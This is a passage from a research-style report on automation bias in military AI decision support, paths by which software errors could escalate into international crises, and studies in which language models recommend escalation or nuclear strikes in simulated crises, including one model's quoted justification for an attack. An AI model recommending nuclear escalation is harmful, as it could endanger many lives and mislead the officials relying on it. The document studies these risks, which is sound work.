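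Better software may also make review harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when people worked with consistently accurate systems than when accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 sound recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent language could make misplaced trust worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that none of the studies it reviewed tested it directly.

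### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what a person already thinks. It can mislead even a reviewer who checks the sources conscientiously. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no source supporting the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

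The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined which group a decision fell into. A physician already inclined to accept the answer may have read the source more generously, so the experiment cannot show that the citations changed anyone's mind. Either way, an intelligence summary with a footnote to a real but irrelevant intercept could get past a reviewer who opened the footnote.

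The software can also repeat the reviewer's own opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Some doctors entered their own answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen the doctor's answers. An officer who tells a model what he suspects before asking for its assessment may therefore mistake a repetition of his own view for an independent one.

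### Options that nobody sees

A reviewer can reject a bad recommendation but can't easily notice when the software has left something out, such as a missile launcher it ranked too low to show.

The same problem affects choices of action, because reviewers may consider only the options the software lists. If a commander asks how to respond to a suspicious troop movement and receives three ways to strike, rejecting the first leads the commander to consider the second. The commander can still reject all three, but may be too busy comparing them to think of waiting six hours or asking the other government for an explanation.

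Designers can widen the list, as Everett and colleagues did by having their model offer five diagnoses where doctors had to give three. But more options take longer to read, and five versions of the same strike are not much better than three. For military use, it would help more to require at least one option without force and to let reviewers see a random sample of what the software left out.

### Loss of skill

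People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

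A decline like this would make automation bias more dangerous, since the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices. Organisations can lose skill even if each employee keeps it. If 20 people with software do the targeting work that once took 2,000, the other 1,980 no longer practise, and new analysts may never learn to build a target file by hand. Regular shifts without the software would preserve some of that knowledge, though work would be slower on those days.

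### Reviewing 1,000 recommendations a day

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations a day for 20 reviewers who each work an eight-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes per recommendation. That time shrinks if the volume grows or headquarters cuts staff.

| Reviewers | 1,000 a day | 2,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 9.6 min | 4.8 min | 1.9 min |
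| 10 | 4.8 min | 2.4 min | 1.0 min |
| 5 | 2.4 min | 1.2 min | 0.5 min |

Even 9.6 minutes is optimistic. If meals, briefings and handovers take two hours of each shift, reviewers have 7.2 minutes for each recommendation. Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If 500 arrived in two hours with seven reviewers on duty, the reviewers would have 1.7 minutes for each.

For comparison, the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case, with all the facts already written out. At 11 minutes each, the 20 reviewers would review about 870 recommendations and leave 130 unexamined.

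Rushing reviewers can make their errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting misjudgements larger. A headquarters that counted only how many mistakes got through might conclude that faster review had done no harm.

Reviewers need not divide their time equally. If they spent 5 minutes on each of 900 routine recommendations, they would have 51 minutes for each of the other 100. Choosing those 100 is the difficult part. If the software chooses them by how confident it is, a badly calibrated model will put its worst errors in the 5-minute group. Choosing by how much harm an error could do would be safer, for example by giving more time to any site near a school or a border.

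### What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is partly an attempt to specify when a person's approval should count. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias erodes this control even when a person formally remains in charge. Lushenko quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz's demanding list of conditions. The user must have adequate information about the target, the system and the context. The system must be predictable, transparent, reliable and properly tested, its operators must be trained, and it must be possible to intervene in time.

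A reviewer with 9.6 minutes might have enough time but not enough information, if the screen shows a label and a score but not the underlying image. A reviewer's authority to reject can also be only formal. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation to a superior, tired reviewers will learn to approve.

American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows less direct control. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, shows why that may be sensible. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep a hand off the control stick, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But the Navy has observed a great many launches, and it has no comparable record for software that predicts whether a neighbouring country will attack.

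Lushenko notes that people often use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" interchangeably, that it is unclear how to measure either, and that neither has much international consensus behind it. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is an ambiguous measure, because a rejection rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations. A headquarters could find out whether reviewers are checking by mixing known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, provided that it removes the ones they miss before anyone acts on them.

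### Remedies for misplaced trust

The evidence that training helps is mixed. The cadets did better than civilians, but the physicians with 20 hours of instruction still followed bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance before deeper knowledge reduces it, although they compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. Training on the particular system, with examples of its mistakes, seems more promising than general lessons about AI.

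Telling people how far to trust a system can help. Cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was unfinished. This difference was sensible, but the young civilians did not show it. The best direct test of a remedy is in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

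Three other language models rated the cases, so the remedy was a second opinion from more AI. It could fail if all the models missed the same errors, and a green light on a wrong answer might be worse than no light. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

Explanations of AI advice have not reliably helped reviewers catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

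Reviewers who have to record their own judgement first can still give up correct answers, as some of the cadets and dermatologists did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant.

That result does not settle the question for military review, because the researchers did not plant errors and the model alone scored 87%. Following an adviser that accurate usually helps. An independent first judgement matters most when the adviser is wrong, and it also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. The model's analysis should be independent too, so the model should not see the reviewer's answer until it has finished.

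A second human reviewer helps only if that person works separately. Reviewing everything twice would cut the time for each review from 9.6 minutes to 4.8, so it makes more sense to reserve second reviews for the recommendations with the most serious consequences and a random sample of the rest.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in a model's answers and observed how people worked. Those who resisted the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the model's answer. Those who relied on the model too much kept returning to its answer. One simple way to encourage the better habit might be for the interface to show the image and the age of each record before the recommendation. But the study observed habits that people already had, so designers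 would still have to test whether imposing them works.

### Comparing whole systems

People also make mistakes without AI, so the right comparison is between the whole old system of staff and procedures and the whole new one, including the software, its reviewers and the time those reviewers have. By that standard, the dermatologists did much better with the model, making 128 errors compared with 215 alone.

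Adding a person can make a good system worse. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases as Everett and colleagues did, doctors with access to a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. If reviewers often discard sound warnings, a rule that lets them overrule the software also causes errors.

But counting all errors equally can be misleading. With the model's help, the dermatologists corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, a ratio of 4.8 to 1. If each new error did more than 4.8 times as much harm as each correction did good, the model's help would have been harmful overall. Doctors may rarely face such a large difference in harm, but a commander might, when one kind of mistake delays a strike and the other hits a neutral country's ship.

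Producing recommendations faster can also increase the total number of errors. Suppose the old staff produced 100 recommendations a day, of which 10% were still wrong after review, and the new system produces 1,000, of which 4% are wrong. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of wrong recommendations has risen from 10 a day to 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the other 960 achieve and how much damage each of the 40 can do.

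## How an error becomes an international crisis

Most wrong recommendations that get past a reviewer never affect a foreign government. One becomes an international crisis only if somebody acts on it, the action affects another government, and that government responds. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution essay with replies from American and Chinese experts, Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

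The initial failure can be a model error that engineers can identify, one they cannot, or a signal distorted by natural conditions, as when sunlight interfered with Soviet satellites in 1983. A government can also start the crisis by using AI in a way that disrupts or destroys something, intentionally or not.

Suppose two states face each other across a strait, and the first uses AI to classify ships.

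| Phase | Inside the first state | What the second state notices |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The software labels a survey ship a minelayer, and an officer accepts the label | Nothing |
| Action | The navy jams the ship's radio | The ship stops answering |
| Effect | The jamming also blocks data from a coastal radar | A gap in its air defences, close to the silent ship |
| Response | Officers watch missile boats leave the second state's harbour | Its own boats going out to find the ship and cover the gap |

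The second state never learns about the wrong label. It loses a ship and a radar at the same moment, which is roughly how an attack might begin. The first state then sees the missile boats as proof that the "minelayer" was part of an operation, so each response prompts another. Sisson notes that any AI either side uses to respond can also fail.

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, Hoffman and Kim's 2023 brief for CSET, connects technical failures to all three kinds of escalation. An offensive operation that uses AI or interferes with a rival's AI can cause unforeseen failures and accidental escalation. Insecure or badly trained software can give leaders false information, which may lead to inadvertent escalation. Deliberate escalation can happen even without a wrong output. A government that discovers a compromised AI system when war seems close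 may doubt that its most important forces will work or survive, and decide to strike first. Militaries adopt AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield, but they then have to worry about when it will fail.

### A malfunction that looks like an attack

FAS describes four ways such errors can lead to instability, beginning with misinterpretation. In a crisis, officials have to decide whether something odd is harmless, a fault in their own equipment or the work of an enemy. If they can't trace how a model reached its output, they may mistake a fault for enemy deception. They can also dismiss real signs of an attack because the output looks strange.

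The rival government knows even less. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that nobody can see from outside how much autonomy a weapon has, and that states find it hard to convince each other that a software failure was an accident. Colin Kahl notes in his reply to Sisson that a drone or satellite that runs AI looks much like one that does not.

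In the strait, the first state could phone the second and explain that its software had misidentified the ship. But a state that had jammed the ship on purpose might say the same thing, so the explanation alone proves little. The explanation would be more convincing if the first state's navy stopped jamming at once and let the ship leave, since a deliberate attacker would give something up by doing so.

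### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

How a government interprets an ambiguous event depends on what it already expected. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large an effect those expectations can have.

Suppose a detector makes one assessment a day. It catches 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, known as the prior, then the chance after the alarm is:

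0.99*p* ÷ [0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)]

In calm times, the prior probability of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. The remaining days would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack when an alarm sounds would be about 1%.

If a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 100, then 1,000 out of 100,000 such days bring an attack, and the detector catches 990 of them. It also produces 99 false alarms on the 99,000 peaceful days. Now 990 of 1,089 alarms are real, or about 91%, even though the detector is no better than before.

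The table adds two priors in between, and a column for a detector that gives false alarms 2% of the time.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After it, with 0.1% false alarms | After it, with 2% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 33% |

If the crisis has made an attack that likely, officials are right to take the alarm more seriously. But they may trust a false alarm if they overestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose the true chance before the alarm is 1 in 10,000, but frightened leaders put it at 1 in 100. They will believe the alarm is 91% likely to be real, when the correct figure is 9%. Using the formula correctly will not reveal their mistake, because the formula does not test whether the initial estimate is accurate.

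A decision support system can itself supply the bad prior. If it has spent a week misclassifying a rival's exercise as preparation for war, leaders will already expect an attack when the alarm sounds. A bad prior can also arise within minutes if two alarms share a source. Suppose the first alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1%. If officers treat the second as independent confirmation, they will apply the rule again from 1% and get 91%. But if both alarms rely on one faulty sensor, the estimate should stay at 1% because the second alarm adds no information.

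False alarms can also spread from one state to another. Suppose one state puts its forces on alert after a false alarm. A second state sees the alert and raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. It will now find its next false alarm persuasive, though it would have dismissed the same signal a week earlier.

A crisis can also make false alarms more common, as it did for the invented warning tool. If they become twenty times as common and the prior chance of attack is 1 in 100, an alarm means a 33% chance of attack instead of 91%. Staff who rely on the peacetime rate will be far too confident that an attack is real. They also may not know the true rates. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train a detector of nuclear attacks on simulated data, so a 99% catch rate would describe its performance on simulations. To be 95% sure that the false alarm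 rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent peaceful assessments with no false alarms.

A 1% chance of attack is still a thousand times the chance before the alarm, so ignoring the alarm would be reckless. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its test case, treats warning as a balance between false and missed alerts that also depends on how much time the response needs. Suppose missing an attack would do 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary alert. Going on alert makes sense if the probability of attack is above about 0.5%, so a 1% chance is enough. But if the rival's reaction makes an unnecessary alert four times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 2%, and a 1% chance is too low to justify going on alert. Waking the leader and checking another sensor would still be sensible, because the rival cannot see either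 step.

### Decision compression

FAS considers decision compression the most structurally significant of its four pathways because it weakens the procedures that would catch errors from the other three. When time is short, leaders consult fewer people, delegate decisions to operational commanders and skip checking information against other sources. They may also worry that a rival will see a pause as weakness. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that leaders of nuclear-armed states could feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation.

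Horowitz also warns that under time pressure people rely more on fast, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and less on slower, deliberate thinking, or System 2. A government that fears losing a fast conventional war might change its nuclear procedures. It could adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or pre-delegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Under either policy, fewer people would have to believe a false alarm before it led to a nuclear launch.

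Faster software can also give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 20 minutes to respond to a possible attack, and its staff need 12 of them to detect and analyse it, leaving the leader 8 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff's work to 2 minutes, the leader has 18. Horowitz argues that quicker detection through AI in early warning could allow more deliberate ("System 2") thinking and reduce the pressure for a hasty strike.

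The gain disappears if the rival speeds up too. If faster planning and faster missiles shrink the 20 minutes to 9, the leader has 7 minutes to decide, one fewer than before either side adopted AI. A government can also lose the gain if its own commanders use the 10 minutes they have saved to strike sooner. Whether AI shortens the time for a decision therefore depends partly on standing orders, which could, for instance, reserve the saved minutes for checking a second source.

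Time pressure also depends on what a government would lose by waiting. If it is sure it could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), it can wait for ground radars to confirm a satellite's warning, but not if it expects to lose its missiles in the first strike.

### Spillover between cyber, conventional and nuclear forces

An error in a conventional operation can raise that fear. Sun Chenghao, another of the experts who replied to Sisson, notes that many missiles, bombers and communication satellites serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and that it is often technically impossible to tell which mission a system is performing. Suppose targeting software recommends a strike on a communications centre because it directs the enemy's air defences. If the centre also carries orders to nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear attack is imminent.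 The planners may not see that danger, because the enemy probably keeps the centre's nuclear role secret.

FAS also describes how a cyber operation that shuts down a power grid or corrupts military data may lead the victim to respond with physical force, either to regain control or to deter another attack. Influence operations can change what leaders believe about an incident while they are deciding how to respond. In both cases, planners who assess only their own part of the conflict will miss the reaction in another.

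AI might also threaten a second-strike capability directly. Horowitz describes how drones and software could track the trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and how sensors in narrow seas could help find missile submarines. A government that believed its rival could do this might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them.

He doubts that the technology will go so far soon. A truck can move between the moment a drone finds it and the moment a missile arrives, and the attacker has to hit all the trucks at once. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would have only a 36% chance of destroying them all. At sea, communication is difficult, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors and much better batteries. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming strike safe, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, because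 the owner of the launchers doesn't know whether the attacker's chance of destroying each one is 95% or 99.9%, and will act on its fears.

### Acts that governments cannot undo

The last pathway FAS describes begins when software output leads to a physical act, such as a missile strike. Officials may discover the error soon afterwards, but by then the rival has drawn conclusions about their intentions.

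Some acts are hard to undo for political reasons. A president who has publicly blamed another country for an attack can withdraw the accusation, but only by admitting a serious mistake in the middle of a confrontation. FAS warns that this difficulty biases leaders towards consistency, so they may defend a decision based on a false report and then make further decisions that depend on it.

The navy in the strait could stop jamming within seconds of learning that the ship was harmless, but if it had fired a torpedo, it would have learned this too late. A planner who doubts a classification can therefore limit the damage by choosing the option that is easiest to stop, even if the software ranks another one higher. This approach fails when the reversible option would be useless, for example against a real minelayer that had nearly finished laying its mines.

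### The case that accidents rarely cause wars

Although an error could lead to war in these ways, many historians and political scientists think this almost never happens. In *Wars are not accidents*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues that leaders have far more control over escalation than theories of inadvertent war assume, because someone must decide how to respond at each step.

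During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet air defences shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. The United States considered retaliatory air strikes, but President Kennedy and his military chiefs held back because they feared a nuclear exchange. In 1983 the Soviet Union mistook a NATO exercise for preparations for a nuclear first strike and mobilised forces, and American commanders chose not to react. The National Interest's *U.S.-China Tensions Are Unlikely to Lead to War* cites two incidents between the United States and China, the 2001 collision involving an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan and the harassment of the American ship *Impeccable* in 2009. Both governments had good reason to calm matters down and did so in each case.

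Leaders can also choose methods that make restraint easier for the other side. As Lin-Greenberg notes, Russia and Iran have shot down American drones to show displeasure without the greater risk of attacking a crewed aircraft. Before Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, it signalled its intentions for nearly two weeks, so Israel and its partners were ready to shoot most of them down. Israel answered by hitting a single radar. In January 2020, after firing missiles at an American base in Iraq, Iran announced that its retaliation was over, and the United States responded with sanctions instead of force.

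Other sceptics object to the idea of accidental war itself. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, say that a military mishap might be a pretext for war but not its cause. In a newspaper column, Hal Brands argues that Egypt's leaders knew they were risking war when they mobilised in the Sinai in 1967, although some people describe the Six-Day War as inadvertent. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's conclusion that countries tend to avoid war when neither side really wants it.

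A mishap does not start a war by itself, as the sceptics say. But several of their examples, including the Iranian attacks of 2020 and 2024, were deliberate and carefully signalled. They show that leaders can limit a confrontation they have planned, which is easier than recognising a software fault in one that nobody planned. Iran had nearly two weeks to make its intentions clear, whereas the second state in the strait would have to judge that same day what had happened to its ship and radar.

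The argument about drones needs a similar qualification. If losing a drone is half as likely to cause escalation as losing a crewed aircraft, but militaries lose three times as many drones because they send them on riskier missions, the total risk rises by half. An error in decision support can also direct a missile at a ship with 200 people on board, with no drone involved.

Lin-Greenberg accepts that restraint can fail. When Israel attacked the Iranian embassy compound in Damascus in 2024, its officials expected a minor retaliation, but Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones. He also thinks new technology makes restraint harder in some ways, because widespread commercial satellites and phones make it harder for governments to hide a clash, and a public that knows about one may demand revenge.

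Taking comfort from past restraint could also make future restraint less likely. Kennedy held back because he feared events would get out of control. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on nuclear strategy, describes the danger of inadvertent escalation as a brake on war between states that can destroy each other. If leaders became convinced that accidents never lead to war, they would have less reason to be careful.

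### Pressure once fighting has begun

In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Barry Posen (1992) studied the forces that faced each other in Europe in the 1980s and asked how a conventional war would affect their nuclear weapons. He concluded that nuclear escalation could arise as a "natural accompaniment" of ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, even if there were no mindless accident and neither side preferred nuclear war. For example, a navy hunting submarines to protect its convoys might sink some that carry nuclear missiles, and each loss would give the enemy more reason to fear for the rest.

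Posen and Lin-Greenberg disagree less than the titles of their works suggest, because Posen assumes that the war has already started, while most of Lin-Greenberg's cases are crises in which leaders could still avoid war. Posen also agrees that leaders make the decisions. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (1982), his earlier article on NATO's northern flank, he urged them to recognise in advance the pressures that could otherwise drive them to choices they neither intended nor wanted.

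By speeding up targeting, AI could produce the pressures Posen describes sooner. If a campaign destroyed a tenth of the enemy's shared radars and communications over two weeks, diplomats would have some time to notice the alarm this caused, but they would not if software helped commanders hit the same targets on the first day. Posen's theory remains largely untested, however, because no two nuclear powers have fought the kind of long, large conventional war he analysed.

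Two articles illustrate how background conditions can connect the two positions. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* compares incidents to sparks in a forest, most of which go out, though one may start a fire after a long drought. The drought corresponds to a high prior in the earlier arithmetic. A researcher interviewed by China Focus described how this could happen around Taiwan. After a small accident, American forces might begin to mobilise, and Chinese leaders might take this as preparation for an attack and decide to strike first.

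Horowitz thinks the pessimists and the optimists about AI could each be right at different times. Militaries may trust a new technology more than it deserves, and the danger to stability is greatest during this period. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it too little and ignore good software that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, their trust should come closer to matching the technology's actual performance. The sequence is plausible, but Horowitz calls his model notional. Frequent updates might disrupt this progression, since officers who have learned the faults of one version may have to start again with the next.

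Horowitz expects a government's confidence in its second-strike capability to matter most in decisions about nuclear automation. A confident nuclear power has little to gain from risky automation, whereas North Korea or perhaps Pakistan might find it more tempting. Autocrats might also prefer machines to officers whose loyalty they doubt. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and other uses. This fits Horowitz's prediction for the United States, although more urgent demands elsewhere would explain it too. These priorities also make an AI error more likely to enter a crisis through conventional operations, where confidence in nuclear retaliation gives commanders less reason to hold back from automation.

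### Evidence that would separate the views

Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI affects nuclear stability. Sisson likewise finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. She suggests that governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or start with the technology closest to deployment. Those methods could help officials decide what to examine first, but they would not show whether the sceptics are right.

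The absence of accidental wars is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose historians agreed on 30 serious mishaps between nuclear powers, none of which led to war. If each had carried an independent 5% risk of war, there would have been a 21% chance of avoiding war in all 30. A risk as high as 9% per mishap would be hard to rule out by the usual statistical standard. Few governments would accept a 5% or 9% risk of war from something that happens every few years.

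Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns against studying only the times states fight and overlooking the many times they step back. A useful record would include both, noting how long leaders had to decide, what they wrongly believed, and what, if anything, made them stop. If leaders showed as much restraint with ten minutes to decide as with ten days, shorter decision times would be less worrying. If they usually stopped because a slow check exposed the mistake, the sceptics' best cases would be reasons to protect the time such checks need.

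Militaries could test some of these claims before a crisis. They can check their logs to see whether staff use the minutes that AI saves to review its output or to act sooner. Planners can count how many sites on a conventional target list also serve nuclear forces, which would indicate how far Posen's concern applies to a modern campaign. To test the argument about drones, researchers would need to compare similar incidents involving crewed and uncrewed craft, including those that governments kept quiet.

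Some of the disagreement would remain even with all of these data. Whether a leader stops after a mishap depends on the leader's fears and advisers, and on what the other government does next. Experiments can vary the deadline or plant a false alarm, but the players know that nobody will die.

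## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

Researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models play the leaders or advise them. The results range from no nuclear strikes to a strike in every run, and much of that range comes from how the researchers designed each game.

### The first simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated a world of eight invented countries over 14 days, with a single model controlling all eight. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, running each model ten times from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack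 and a neutral scenario.

The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. It therefore takes 30 de-escalatory actions to offset one nuclear strike in the score. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, with its average score rising from about 10 to 26. All the models built up their armed forces. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days, but most of the increases weren't statistically significant either.

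GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear strikes for about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose them about 7% of the time. It once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues do not consider GPT-4-Base representative of the models people use.

A higher average escalation score doesn't necessarily mean that a model took more severe actions. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, but GPT-4 took no violent action, while 2.6% of Llama-2-Chat's actions were violent and a few were nuclear. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions, and its many small escalations added up. A government worried about catastrophe would need to look at the most severe actions separately.

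These models are now several generations old, so their rates are only of historical interest. The design remains more useful, and later researchers have mostly varied parts of it.

### Deadlines, and points for aggression

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

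In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using battlefield nuclear weapons, and 76% reached the level of threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The 95% figure could arise even if models chose nuclear strikes only occasionally, because a game averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would contain at least one. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose actions at or above the threshold for nuclear use more than 11% of the time. The 95% may also include games in which a model only threatened a strike, because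 Payne's ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a battlefield strike.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against another company's model. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. A government that tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

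However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, "all options must be considered" because the regime might fall. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

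The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession while its opponent advanced would usually lose territory, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

Payne's other unusual rule was that accidents could make a player's action more severe, but never milder. Once a player chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which an accident escalated. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war deliberately. The LessWrong critique objects that the paper still describes GPT-5.2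 as "willing" to reach that level.

Payne responds to the criticism that his Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that the setting did not dictate their behavior, because each model played both sides and they behaved very differently from one another in the same scenarios. That is a fair point about the differences between models, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would have been in a game that rewarded compromise.

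### The same question, five times

A large test published in August 2026 used short scenarios instead of a game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

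Half of the scenarios were crises with five possible responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

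A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, two headquarters that each ask it once have a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of getting conflicting advice about whether to make one.

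Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The researchers set it to 1, which allows a lot of randomness. Developers can lower it to make answers more consistent, but this would only hide how close the model was to giving different advice. Consistency also doesn't make advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these crises, and it recommended nuclear use most often.

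Models are also inconsistent when they write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), all five models tested gave answers that differed in substance as well as wording. They were more consistent when responding to a specific incident than when advising on the crisis in general, perhaps because fewer responses were reasonable.

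Models' recommendations also depend on the options they are given. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier CSIS test, gave models either two or three possible responses to a crisis. When the three options included a threat of force, some models often recommended it. A test that offers only force or restraint can therefore miss cases where a model would recommend a middle course.

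Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added to see what their list of answers had left out. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. On arms control, where the original options were only to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperating on conditions each time. Across all topics, most of the alternatives that models proposed resembled an option already on the list, so the crisis results are more reliable than the arms control ones.

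### Whose side the model is on, and in what language

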